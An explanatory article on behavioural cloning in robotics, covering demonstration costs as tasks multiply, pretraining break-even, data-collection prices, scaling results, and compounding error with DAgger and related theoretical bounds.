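# Learning from human demonstrations: why the cost grows with the number of tasks, and the limits of behavioural cloning

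## What is behavioural cloning, and what does it ask of people?

Behavioural cloning is a method of training a machine to do a task by having it copy recorded demonstrations by someone who can already do it. For example, a person might steer a pair of robot arms through folding a shirt fifty times while a computer records the camera images and the arms' movements. A neural network then learns to predict, from the images, the movement the person made next. When its predictions are good enough, engineers connect its output to the motors and let the robot fold on its own. Park and Levine (2026) note in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that modern large-scale robot control rests mainly on this method and its close relatives. Chatbot developers also use a version of it when they fine-tune a language model on answers that people have written.

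A *policy* is the rule that maps what a machine observes to its next action, and is now usually a neural network. A *demonstration* is a recording of someone doing the task, stored as a sequence of observations and matching actions. The person doing the task is the *teacher*, called the "expert" in theory papers and the "tutor" in some robotics papers. *Imitation learning* covers every method that learns a policy from demonstrations. Behavioural cloning is the simplest of these because it treats the problem as ordinary supervised learning, with the observation as the input and the teacher's action as the correct output.

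The main alternative within imitation learning is inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the teacher's goal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares it with behavioural cloning, using the example of a robot that must drive across a city quickly. A cloned policy learns to turn right at the junction where the teacher turned right, but has little information about what to do at a junction the teacher never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might instead infer that the teacher prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, so the robot could choose such roads elsewhere.

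### Why people demonstrate at all

Instead of using cloning, engineers can program a robot's behaviour directly, or they can define a score, called a reward, and let the robot learn by trial and error how to earn it (reinforcement learning). Both run into trouble with everyday jobs. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a good reward is hard to write, that an optimiser may exploit a bad one in unwanted ways, and that letting a robot experiment can be expensive or dangerous. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source library for robot learning, gives the same two reasons for cloning: there is no reward to design, and exploration poses less risk.

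Some knowledge is also hard to put into words or numbers. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Most people can judge this, but hardly anyone could state the rule. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) make a related point about prising the lid off a small condiment cup. An engineer planning that motion in advance would need a physical model of how the cup slides when nudged and how the lid bends. A policy that reacts to visual feedback from the lid can be much simpler.

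Demonstration is not always the right choice. Gammelli and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may work better where a good simulator makes practice easy and safe. They also warn that the robot may not improve if its teacher is inconsistent or not very good at the task.

### The training objective

Suppose the recordings hold $N$ pairs, each made up of an observation $o_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the teacher took at that moment. Write the policy as $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network. Training searches for the $\theta$ that makes the average loss as small as possible:

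$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\, a_i\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from the teacher's. For a joint angle, it can be the squared difference. If the teacher turned the elbow to 40 degrees and the policy's output is 43, that pair adds 9 to the sum. Many policies output a probability for each possible action, because people do not always do the same thing in the same scene. The usual loss is then $-\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$, which is small when the policy gave a high probability to what the teacher did.

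The formula doesn't measure whether the shirt ends up folded. It also covers only situations that the teacher got into, and a policy acting by itself will get into others, where small errors can lead to larger ones. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee success, as *Physical AI* stresses. Someone has to run a cloned policy to find out whether it works. Park and Levine trained policies in simulation on 10,000 and 30,000 scripted episodes, which they had designed to resemble human demonstrations, and tracked the loss on recordings held back from training. On both tasks, this held-out loss reached its lowest point early and then rose, yet the policies at the end of training did the task substantially better than the policies at the low point.

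### One task from recording to rollout

ALOHA, a system built by Zhao and colleagues, is a good example because it is cheap (under $20,000) and others have adopted its methods. It has two pairs of robot arms. The teacher moves the smaller pair, the leaders, by hand, and the larger pair, the followers, copies the movement of every joint. Giving a demonstration by steering the robot itself is called *teleoperation*. Four ordinary webcams record the demonstration, one from the front, one from above and one on each follower's wrist.

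When a teacher demonstrates how to slot a battery into place, the computer stores a record 50 times a second. Each record contains an observation and an action. The observation is the four camera images plus the followers' current joint positions, and the action is the leaders' joint positions. The followers' positions alone would not capture how hard the teacher was pressing. When the battery resists, the teacher pushes the leader arm a little past the point the follower can reach, and the gap between the two determines how hard the motors press.

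The teacher repeats this until there are 50 demonstrations, about ten minutes of recorded motion. At 50 records a second, that gives about 30,000 observation-action pairs, but neighbouring pairs are nearly identical and the whole set shows only 50 attempts at the job. The network then trains on the pairs. In this case it learns to predict a short run of future actions at once instead of a single one, a technique known as *action chunking*. Zhao and colleagues keep the version with the lowest held-out loss, though Park and Levine's simulations cast doubt on that rule.

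The trained policy then attempts the task with no teacher at the controls. Each attempt is called a *rollout*. The network takes in data from the cameras and joint sensors and outputs target positions for both arms. The motors move the arms towards those positions, and the loop repeats until the battery is in or the attempt has failed. ALOHA learned six tasks this way and succeeded in 80 to 90% of rollouts on tasks such as inserting the battery and opening the condiment cup.

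*Flash ALOHA* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still uses 50 demonstrations per task and the same type of network, and reports success rates above 80%, now at close to human speed. Its robot folds a pair of shorts in about six seconds. The main change is that the teacher guides the robot's own arms by hand, because leader arms and similar controls force people to move slowly and carefully, and a policy trained on slow demonstrations is slow too.

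### ALVINN and the first warning

Histories of behavioural cloning usually start with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. The first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images instead of copying a driver, because Pomerleau, in *ALVINN*, thought it too hard to collect enough pictures of real roads in varied conditions. Each image was labelled with the curve that would bring the van back to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The trained network steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Training took half an hour once the image generator existed, whereas other groups at the university had spent many months tuning conventional vision software to reach a similar level.

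He was already planning to train the network on a human's driving. He wrote that it would need examples of how to get back to the road centre after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

By 1991 Pomerleau was training his network on a person's driving. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network that learned from about five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour and could then steer the van at up to 20, including on stretches of road that were not in its training data. As Pomerleau had predicted, the recordings contained no examples of steering back from off course, because a competent driver stays in the middle of the lane. He used software to create these examples. It shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of a quarter of a metre, so that the van appeared to be off course,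 and corrected the steering angle to match. Fourteen of every fifteen new training examples therefore showed a position the driver had never been in.

The same paper describes two other precautions that resemble modern practice. On a long straight road the network would start to lose its ability to take bends, so Pomerleau kept a changing store of 200 varied scenes to train on. He also replaced some of the stored scenes at random, so that the driver's occasional steering mistakes could not accumulate in the store.

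The shifting trick worked because a geometric formula gives the steering angle that brings the van back when it is, say, a metre too far left. No comparable formula exists for correcting a half-inserted battery. For most jobs that robots do with their hands, examples of recovery have to come from a person or from practice.

### The price in human effort

Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer (2011), in *Constraining the Size Growth of the Task Space*, considered personal robots that keep learning new skills as their users' needs change. They named three limits on learning from a human teacher: the teacher's patience, ambiguous human input, and the *correspondence problem*. Input is ambiguous when a demonstration leaves it unclear what the learner should copy. The correspondence problem arises because the teacher's body differs from the learner's, so someone or something has to work out which robot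 action matches which human one. They added that a robot which depends heavily on its teacher soon discourages the user from teaching it. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2012), in *Interactive Learning Gives the Tempo to an Intrinsically Motivated Robot Learner*, listed the same three drawbacks of human guidance in a table, with the transfer of knowledge from person to robot as its advantage.

Both papers assumed this list rather than testing it. They used it to motivate robots that practise alone and take only occasional demonstrations, and neither measured how quickly a teacher tires. In the 2012 air-hockey experiment, the "teacher" was a set of 500 stored examples, which could not tire. Still, the list has held up as a description of what goes wrong. Nguyen (2024), in *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, later added lapses of attention and memory,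 suboptimal demonstrations and whole regions of a task that nobody thinks to teach. She also wrote that as the number of tasks grows, learning requires more data of higher quality, which raises the cost of human tutoring.

As that claim implies, behavioural cloning depends mainly on having enough data and a skilled, patient teacher.

Getting enough training data is harder for robots than for language models. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, observes that GPT-3 could train on about 300 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of text, largely from the internet, while no comparable public stock of robot data exists. People have to produce that data by operating real robots. Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, say that each task usually requires hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, so ALOHA's 50 is at the low end.

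The quality of demonstrations matters because the policy learns only by copying the teacher, including the teacher's hesitations, bad habits and, as *Flash ALOHA* found, pace. People also get tired and careless, which limits both the number of demonstrations and their quality. Zhao and colleagues hung ALOHA's leader arms on rubber bands to take some of the weight, and one benefit they mention is that a teacher can keep going for more than half an hour.

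Teleoperation removes most of the correspondence problem but makes demonstrating harder. The teacher steers the robot itself, so every recorded action is one the robot can perform. But the teacher has to work through an awkward machine, often with no sense of touch, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the data collected this way is useful for training.

### What counts as one task

Any figure for "demonstrations per task" depends on what the researchers count as a task, and there is no agreed unit. Dreczkowski and colleagues are unusually explicit about theirs. Their broadest category is a skill, such as "open" or "insert". The next is that skill applied to one type of object with one kind of motion, so opening an oven door sideways is separate from opening one downwards. They define a task as that narrower skill performed on one particular object, such as unzipping a round pink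 handbag; unzipping a different handbag is another task. Each task also involves a single interaction, so picking something up and putting it down somewhere else counts as two.

Other groups define a task much more broadly. Yao and colleagues count clearing a table as one task, though the robot pulls a tray closer and then moves a cup, a bowl, a spoon and a plate into it. By the stricter count, that is at least eight tasks. At the other extreme, Nguyen and colleagues trained a robot arm to cast a fishing line and treated every point on the water where the hook might land as a separate goal, which makes the number of tasks infinite.

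The reported number of demonstrations can depend on the unit chosen, even when the teacher does the same amount of work. In one experiment, Dreczkowski and colleagues kept the total at 150 demonstrations and the number of narrower skills at ten, but spread the demonstrations over 10, then 30, then 50 objects. Demonstrations per task fell from 15 to 5 to 3, while demonstrations per skill stayed at 15. A report that a robot needs only three demonstrations per task is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how alike the tasks were.

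## How does the cost grow with the number of tasks?

If each task needs its own demonstrations, teaching a robot twice as many tasks takes twice as long. It can take less time if experience with earlier tasks helps with later ones, or more if the later tasks are harder.

### A formula for the cost

Suppose a robot has to learn $T$ tasks and needs $d$ usable demonstrations of each. One demonstration takes $t$ hours, including the time to put everything back in place for the next. Only a share $u$ of the recordings is good enough to train on, and a teacher and a robot together cost $c$ an hour. Then:

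$$\text{Cost} = \frac{T \times d \times t}{u} \times c$$

Suppose each of 1,000 tasks needs 200 demonstrations, at two minutes per demonstration. If every recording is usable, collecting the 200,000 demonstrations takes about 6,700 hours, or between three and four years of full-time work for one person. If only half are usable, collecting 200,000 usable demonstrations takes about 13,300 hours.

Recordings usually last much less than two minutes, but preparing the scene can take far longer than doing the task. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) recorded a simple pick-and-place task on a cheap robot arm, and his demonstrations lasted 17 seconds on average. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter Inside China's Machine, draws on a reporter's visit to a data-collection site run by the Chinese robot maker AgiBot. One station there, set up as a drinks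 shop, produced about 200 clips a day, or one every two to three minutes over a shift of 7.5 to 9.5 hours. Clips in AgiBot's published dataset average only 10.7 seconds. The staff moved the items after every take and switched to different cups and bags after every ten.

The usable share of the data also varies. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, recorded people working with hand-held grippers and could use about 90% of the recordings. They lost the rest mainly because software has to work out the gripper's position from camera images, which is hard in front of a plain background. There is no comparable figure for teleoperation, only Potter's impression that a fraction of the data is useful. Robot makers told the news service Yicai that the data they buy from collection companies varies in quality, according to *China's Embodied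 AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026). The newsletter describes a site in Shandong province where collectors have to repeat any take that falls short of the standard, and failed attempts don't count towards their daily quota.

### How many demonstrations earlier systems used

The large robot datasets of 2022 and 2023 average about 200 demonstrations per task. For *BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022), a Google project to train one policy on many tasks, seven operators recorded 25,877 demonstrations of 100 tasks on 12 robots. Google's RT-1 (2022) used about 130,000 demonstrations. MT-ACT (2023), from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, used only about 7,500 because it covered fewer tasks.

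| System | Demonstrations | Tasks | Average per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Z | 25,877 | 100 | 259 |
| RT-1 | about 130,000 | 744 | 175 |
| MT-ACT | about 7,500 | 38 | 197 |

The averages are similar but rest on different ways of counting. RT-1 treats each written instruction as a task, so picking up a different object counts as a new task. In BC-Z, only 11,108 of the recordings show a person doing the task from start to finish. In the other 14,769, the policy attempted the task while a person watched and took over when it was about to go wrong.

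Collecting RT-1's data took 13 robots 17 months. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* estimates that this produced only about 390 hours of recordings, assuming the clips were as short as AgiBot's. If that is right, each robot produced less than two hours of finished data a month on average.

An average also gives little idea of how many demonstrations a particular task will need. Jang and colleagues trained separate policies for four tasks, with more than 300 demonstrations for each, and all four had a success rate of zero. They suspected that the tasks varied too much for that amount of data. They also taught a robot to open doors, using 12,000 real demonstrations in 24 meeting rooms and 36,000 in simulation, and it then opened 94% of doors it had not seen before. ALOHA Unleashed (2024), a successor to ALOHA, used about 8,000 demonstrations for a single task.

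A few difficult tasks can therefore take up much of the demonstration time. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 tasks in the illustration need 200 demonstrations each and the other ten need 8,000 each. The total rises from 6,700 hours to about 9,300, with those ten tasks taking 29% of it. Their true share would probably be higher, because each demonstration of a hard task also tends to take longer.

### When pretraining pays for itself

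The formula so far assumes that the robot learns every task from nothing. Many developers now train a policy on a large, mixed collection of data first (pretraining) and then adapt it to each new task with fewer demonstrations (fine-tuning). This adds a fixed cost of $P$ hours for the pretraining data and reduces the hours for each new task to a fraction $r$ of what they were. Write $h = dt/u$ for the hours that one task takes without pretraining. Then:

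$$\text{Hours} = P + T \times r \times h$$

Pretraining saves $(1-r)h$ hours per task, so it breaks even when the number of tasks reaches

$$T = \frac{P}{(1-r)\,h}$$

Suppose, in the same example, that 1,700 hours of pretraining data reduce the data needed per task to 30% of the original amount. Both figures are taken from a Toyota Research Institute study. Each task then takes 2 hours instead of 6.7, so the time saved equals the 1,700 hours of pretraining data after about 364 tasks. With 1,000 tasks, the team would spend 3,700 hours in total instead of 6,700. With only 100 tasks, pretraining would increase the total from 670 hours to 1,900.

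The break-even point depends heavily on how difficult the tasks are:

| Demonstrations per task | Hours for 1,000 tasks without pretraining | Hours for 1,000 tasks with pretraining | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,700 | 2,200 | 1,457 |
| 200 | 6,700 | 3,700 | 364 |
| 1,000 | 33,300 | 11,700 | 73 |
| 8,000 | 266,700 | 81,700 | 9 |

Pretraining looks best for hard tasks, provided that it still cuts the number of demonstrations they need to 30%. That is far from certain, since a task may be hard because little in the pretraining data resembles it.

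The effect of the usable share depends on which recordings the team has to discard. If it discards half of its new recordings but already has clean pretraining data, the cost per task without pretraining doubles and the break-even point falls to 182 tasks. If it also discards half of its pretraining recordings, the fixed cost doubles too, and the break-even point is again 364 tasks.

The illustration also counts an hour of pretraining data as an hour of work, but with resets, an hour of recordings takes longer than that to make. If it took two hours, the break-even point would rise to about 730 tasks. However, someone who downloads a policy that others have pretrained spends no time collecting the pretraining data, and so saves work from the first task.

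### Why one task can need thousands of demonstrations

A policy that can pour water from one bottle in one kitchen may fail with another bottle or in another kitchen. If the robot has to handle both kinds of change, the number of demonstrations per task is the number of settings times the number of demonstrations in each. Lin and colleagues used more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 rollouts to measure how much each factor contributes.

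Most of their experiments involved two tasks, pouring water into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat. In the most demanding experiment, they recorded each task in 32 places, with a different object in each place and 120 demonstrations for each place-object pair. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these pairs, and on anything from 1/32 of the recordings to all of them. They tested each policy in eight new places, with two new objects in each. Testers scored every step of the task, and a perfect performance counted as 1.

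With $S$ as the score and $X$ as the number of pairs, the results roughly followed a power law:

$$1 - S = \beta X^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is negative, so each doubling of the number of pairs shrinks the remaining gap to a perfect score by the same proportion. The same kind of law held when only the objects or only the places varied, although new places seemed harder than new objects. With one place and eight training objects, the score on new objects was above 0.8.

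Adding more demonstrations in the same settings helped much less. The score rose quickly at first, then levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair (400 in total for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32). Recording several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but the benefit was negligible with 16. A team with a fixed budget is therefore better off moving to a new place with a new object after about 50 demonstrations.

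Lin and colleagues tested this advice on two further tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. With 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations for each pair, the robot succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of attempts, respectively, in places it had never seen. ALOHA also used 50 demonstrations per task, so achieving this reliability in new places took 32 times as much data. Dreczkowski and colleagues, who count each object as a separate task, would call this 32 tasks with 50 demonstrations each.

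The work was still fairly quick. Four people collected the data for both new tasks in one afternoon, about 800 demonstrations each. If the afternoon lasted five hours, each person recorded a demonstration about every 22 seconds, far less than the two minutes in the illustration. They could work this fast because they held the gripper in their own hands instead of steering a robot.

Lin and colleagues predict from the power law that high reliability, a score of 0.99 on the mouse task, would take 1,191 pairs. With 50 demonstrations per pair, that is nearly 60,000 demonstrations of one simple task. The score with 32 pairs was 0.93, so closing most of the remaining gap would take 37 times as much data. They did not test this prediction, and it extrapolates far from a curve with only six points, so the exact number deserves little trust. The general pattern, that each further improvement takes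 more data than the last, is better supported.

### From 12 to 200 demonstrations in one setting

Lin and colleagues expect that more delicate tasks may need more than 50 demonstrations per setting, and Cowling found a large benefit beyond 50 even on an easy task. His robot, an SO-101 arm that costs a few hundred dollars in parts, had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. He trained four kinds of policy on sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, each containing the smaller ones, and tested every policy on the same ten arrangements of the balls.

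Two of the policies learned the task from scratch: ACT, the type of network ALOHA used, and Diffusion Policy, which refines random numbers step by step into a series of movements. The other two, $\pi_{0.5}$ and the smaller SmolVLA, had already learned from recordings of many other robot tasks. The table gives successes out of total attempts.

| Policy | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
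| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

ACT gained more from the second 50 demonstrations than from the first. Its success rate was 45% with 50 and 93% with 100. Recordings of the attempts show why. With 12 demonstrations, the gripper usually closed in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it often reached the ball but then lost it, and with 100 it rarely made either mistake.

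Pretraining helped most when demonstrations were scarce. With 25 demonstrations, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 70% of attempts, while ACT needed between 50 and 100 to reach the same rate. Pretraining therefore cut the number of demonstrations needed to between a quarter and a half of what ACT required, consistent with the 30% in the illustration. For a success rate of 90% it saved nothing, because $\pi_{0.5}$ never reached that rate. So even for a single pretrained policy, the fraction $r$ depends on how reliable the robot has to be.

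These results come from one task, one arm and one operator. The 40 attempts leave an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way, so ACT's lead at 100 and 200 demonstrations could be chance. Cowling also used the same length of training for every amount of data, so a policy with 200 demonstrations went over each one about one-seventeenth as often as a policy with 12. Longer training might have raised the scores on the right-hand side of the table.

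Some changes that required no new demonstrations made more difference than extra data. Diffusion Policy at first succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts, and in 106 of those attempts the arm never started to move. Each demonstration began with a few seconds before the operator did anything, and the policy had apparently learned to copy this pause. After Cowling cut out the pauses, 49 of 150 attempts succeeded (the results in the table), so how much of the data is usable depends partly on editing. The choice of which parts of $\pi_{0.5}$ to adjust mattered even more. A method that changes less than a tenth of a percent of the network succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts, while the version in the table succeeded in 130 of 200.

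Testing also takes people's time, which the cost formula leaves out. The 225 demonstrations that Cowling recorded amount to about an hour of motion. The 1,340 test attempts took up to 30 seconds each, plus 20 seconds to put the balls back, for a total of up to 19 hours. Most users would test far less than a researcher comparing four policies. Even so, 40 attempts per task at that pace would add about 550 hours for 1,000 tasks, and pretraining would not reduce this. Jang and colleagues also had to divide robot time between measuring success and recording more demonstrations. Their partial solution was to count how often the supervising person had to step in, which tracked the success rate reasonably well.

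### What an hour of data costs

The most detailed recent prices come from China, where companies and local governments have set up dozens of sites with staff who steer robots all day. According to *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, these workers earn 21 to 26 yuan an hour (about $3 to $4), while the finished data sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour. Labour accounts for part of this gap, because each hour of recordings takes many hours of work. AgiBot's drinks-shop station yields about 36 minutes of recordings per day, so one hour of recordings takes 13 to 16 hours of work.

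| Cost of one hour of recordings, in yuan | At the rate of the drinks-shop station | At the average rate of the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 265–416 | 1,431–2,244 |
| Robot, over three years | 473 | 2,555 |
| Total | about 740–890 | about 3,990–4,800 |

The second column is higher because the site's total output implies only 6.6 minutes of recordings per robot per day. Breakdowns, idle robots and time spent rebuilding scenes could explain the difference. Neither column includes the cost of premises or quality checks, so the data may well sell for less than it costs to make. The estimate relies on press reports of visits to the site, and on the newsletter's assumption that AgiBot had recorded little beyond the million or so clips it mentioned. If it had recorded much more, the second column would be too high.

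At these rates, the 200,000 demonstrations in the illustration would cost between 440,000 and 2.9 million yuan, or very roughly $60,000 to $400,000, if each were as short as AgiBot's clips. Uncertainty about how busy the robots are affects this estimate far more than the wage does.

Leaving out the robot makes recording cheaper. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data* reports that companies offer around 20 yuan an hour to people who collect data with hand-held grippers. A woman in her 50s earns the same for filming herself doing chores six hours a day, according to a Rest of World article republished by Scroll.in. Pay elsewhere can be much higher, and Entrepreneur magazine mentions up to $50 an hour for recording household chores.

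But a video of someone's hands contains no joint angles or motor commands, so turning it into training data takes further work. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) reports an estimate that an unnamed industry expert gave the newsletter ChinaTalk: capturing an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan, and preparing it costs another 500 to 700. If this one second-hand estimate is about right, an hour of prepared footage costs 600 to 800 yuan, about the same as an hour of teleoperation data on the Chinese market. However, an hour of continuous footage may show more varied activity than an hour of near-identical clips.

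These prices matter most for pretraining, where the amounts of data under discussion are now very large. Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Adopts New Training Data Model* reports that collections of human recordings can now reach 500,000 hours. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, estimates that general-purpose robot models need about 10 million hours of real data, according to *China's data regulator plans standards for embodied AI* (2026). An executive at AgiBot, which sells such data, puts the figure at 100 million hours.

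At 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, 10 million hours would cost 5 to 10 billion yuan. With the other numbers in the illustration unchanged, a team would need to teach more than 2 million tasks before the time saved matched those 10 million hours, or 1.5 million if new tasks required no demonstrations at all. No single robot owner has that many tasks, so spending this much makes sense only if the model can do things that task-by-task teaching could never achieve, or if a great many owners share the result. But EconoTimes notes that buyers of made-to-order footage may insist on exclusive rights, which prevent the seller from offering the same recordings to anyone else.

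## Why do small copying errors grow into failures?

When a cloned policy acts by itself, its actions determine which situations it meets. Suppose it steers slightly too far to the left. The next camera image shows the road a little off-centre, which is rare in the recordings, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets is called *distribution shift*, and the resulting growth of small mistakes into larger ones is called *compounding error*.

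The faster errors grow, the rarer or smaller they have to be at the start. With plain cloning, the main way to reduce them is to collect more demonstrations, which raises the cost of teaching.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the problem can get. Let $T$ be the *horizon*, the number of consecutive actions in the task (in the cost formula, $T$ was the number of tasks). Let $\epsilon$ be the probability, averaged over the steps, that the policy's action differs from the teacher's in a situation the teacher got into. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost of an attempt. With $\hat\pi$ for the learner's policy and $\pi^*$ for the teacher's, the bound is:

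$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal argument for it. Suppose that the first mistake leaves the policy completely lost, so that every step from then on costs 1. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and it ruins the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. The expected number of ruined steps is therefore:

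$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\epsilon \;\le\; T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make the first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can ruin. The sum is only about half of $T^2\epsilon$ because the mistakes are spread evenly over the task. If all the mistakes happen at the first step, the policy can go wrong there with probability $T\epsilon$ and ruin all $T$ steps, which gives the full $T^2\epsilon$.

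The table shows what this means for a policy that matches the teacher 99.99% of the time ($\epsilon = 0.0001$).

| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one mistake | 1% | 9.5% |
| Steps ruined if each mistake ruins only one ($T\epsilon$) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Steps ruined if the first mistake is fatal | 0.5 | 48 |
| Upper bound ($T^2\epsilon$) | 1 | 100 |

ALOHA takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds. Making a task ten times as long leads to ten times as much extra error if the policy recovers from each mistake immediately, and about a hundred times as much if it never recovers.

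To keep the total extra cost the same when the horizon doubles, $\epsilon$ has to fall to a quarter of its value. If the error rate is inversely proportional to the amount of data, that takes four times as many demonstrations. Keeping the share of lost steps the same takes only twice as many.

### DAgger: labels for the learner's own mistakes

More demonstrations of the same kind do not always reduce the errors that lead to failure. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a simple steering policy for a kart-racing game in which the track floats in space. When the policy was trained on a person's laps, the kart kept falling off, and recording more laps made no difference. The laps were nearly all alike, so they contained almost no examples of how to recover from a mistake.

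Pomerleau had solved this problem for ALVINN by shifting the camera images in software. Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works without a formula for the correct steering angle, because the teacher provides it:

1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and the computer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy attempts the task, and the computer records every situation it reaches, including those the teacher would never have got into.
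3. The teacher gives the action that he or she would have taken in each of these situations.
4. The computer adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the engineers keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The teacher can also take control part of the time in early rounds, because a poor first policy may otherwise spend most of its time in situations a better one would never reach.

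In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never after 15. Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program with full access to the game's state. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a cloned policy that ended up right against one had no example to follow and often stayed stuck. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but this produced labels showing how to get free, and later policies were able to do so.

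The guarantee for DAgger replaces one of the two factors of $T$ with a number $u$:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the situations reached over $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with the horizon. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately.

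The bound $uT\epsilon$ comes from considering an attempt in which the learner controls the first part and the teacher controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later passes one action from the teacher to the learner. This changes the cost only if the learner chooses a different action from the teacher, which happens with probability $\epsilon$ on average and raises the cost by at most $u$. It takes $T$ such moves to give the learner control of the whole attempt, so the total increase is at most $uT\epsilon$.

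The improvement depends on *recoverability*, the teacher's ability to correct a mistake within a few steps. For example, the teacher can steer a kart back when it drifts towards the edge. If $u$ is 5, the policy in the table would have an extra cost of at most 0.5 instead of 100 over 1,000 steps, ignoring the constant. But if a robot drops an egg, nobody can undo the damage, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is then no better than $T^2\epsilon$.

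Ross and Bagnell's $\epsilon$ measures errors only in the situations the teacher encounters, while DAgger's $\epsilon_N$ measures them in the situations that the successive policies reach. These are more varied, so it may be harder for one policy to get all of them right. DAgger also places a burden on the teacher, who must name the right action in situations that the policy created. The human takeovers in the BC-Z project also produced examples of recovery.

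### Is the quadratic growth unavoidable?

Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which the extra cost grows with $T^2\epsilon$. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the example assumes a policy with error rate $\epsilon$. Behavioural cloning would solve that problem perfectly after a single demonstration. The example therefore left open whether a better method, or a learner that makes full use of its data, could avoid the quadratic growth.

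To answer this, Rajaraman and colleagues studied tasks with a finite number of possible situations, $|S|$, and asked how far a learner must fall short of the teacher after $N$ demonstrations. Behavioural cloning can copy the teacher exactly in any situation that appears in the recordings. Its errors come only from situations that none of the demonstrations happened to include, and at each step the chance of meeting one is at most about $|S|/N$. Putting this in place of $\epsilon$ gives an expected shortfall of at most about:

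$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{N}$$

They then proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. This holds even if the learner can act in the environment for $N$ attempts and ask the teacher what to do at every step, as DAgger does. The learner has to guess in a situation it has never met, because it knows neither what the teacher would do nor where each action leads. In the worst case, it cannot recover from a wrong guess. This result is compatible with the DAgger guarantee because $u$ can be as large as the horizon in such tasks.

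Knowing how the environment responds to each action does help. Rajaraman and colleagues designed a method for learners that have this knowledge, for example from an accurate simulator. The method splits the demonstrations into two halves. The learner copies the teacher in every situation that appears in the first half. In the remaining situations, it chooses actions so that it passes through them about as often as the demonstrations in the second half do. The shortfall then grows at most with $T^{3/2}$ instead of $T^2$, an improvement of about 32 times at 1,000 steps. The method is hard to compute exactly, so the result is mainly evidence of how much a simulator can help.

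Under different assumptions, a longer horizon need not require more demonstrations. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) discusses a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra for cloning with the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$. Their guarantee does not get worse with the horizon if the total penalty for an attempt has a fixed limit, as when each attempt is scored only as a success or a failure. The policy must also use the same rule at every step, and the network must be able to represent the teacher's policy.

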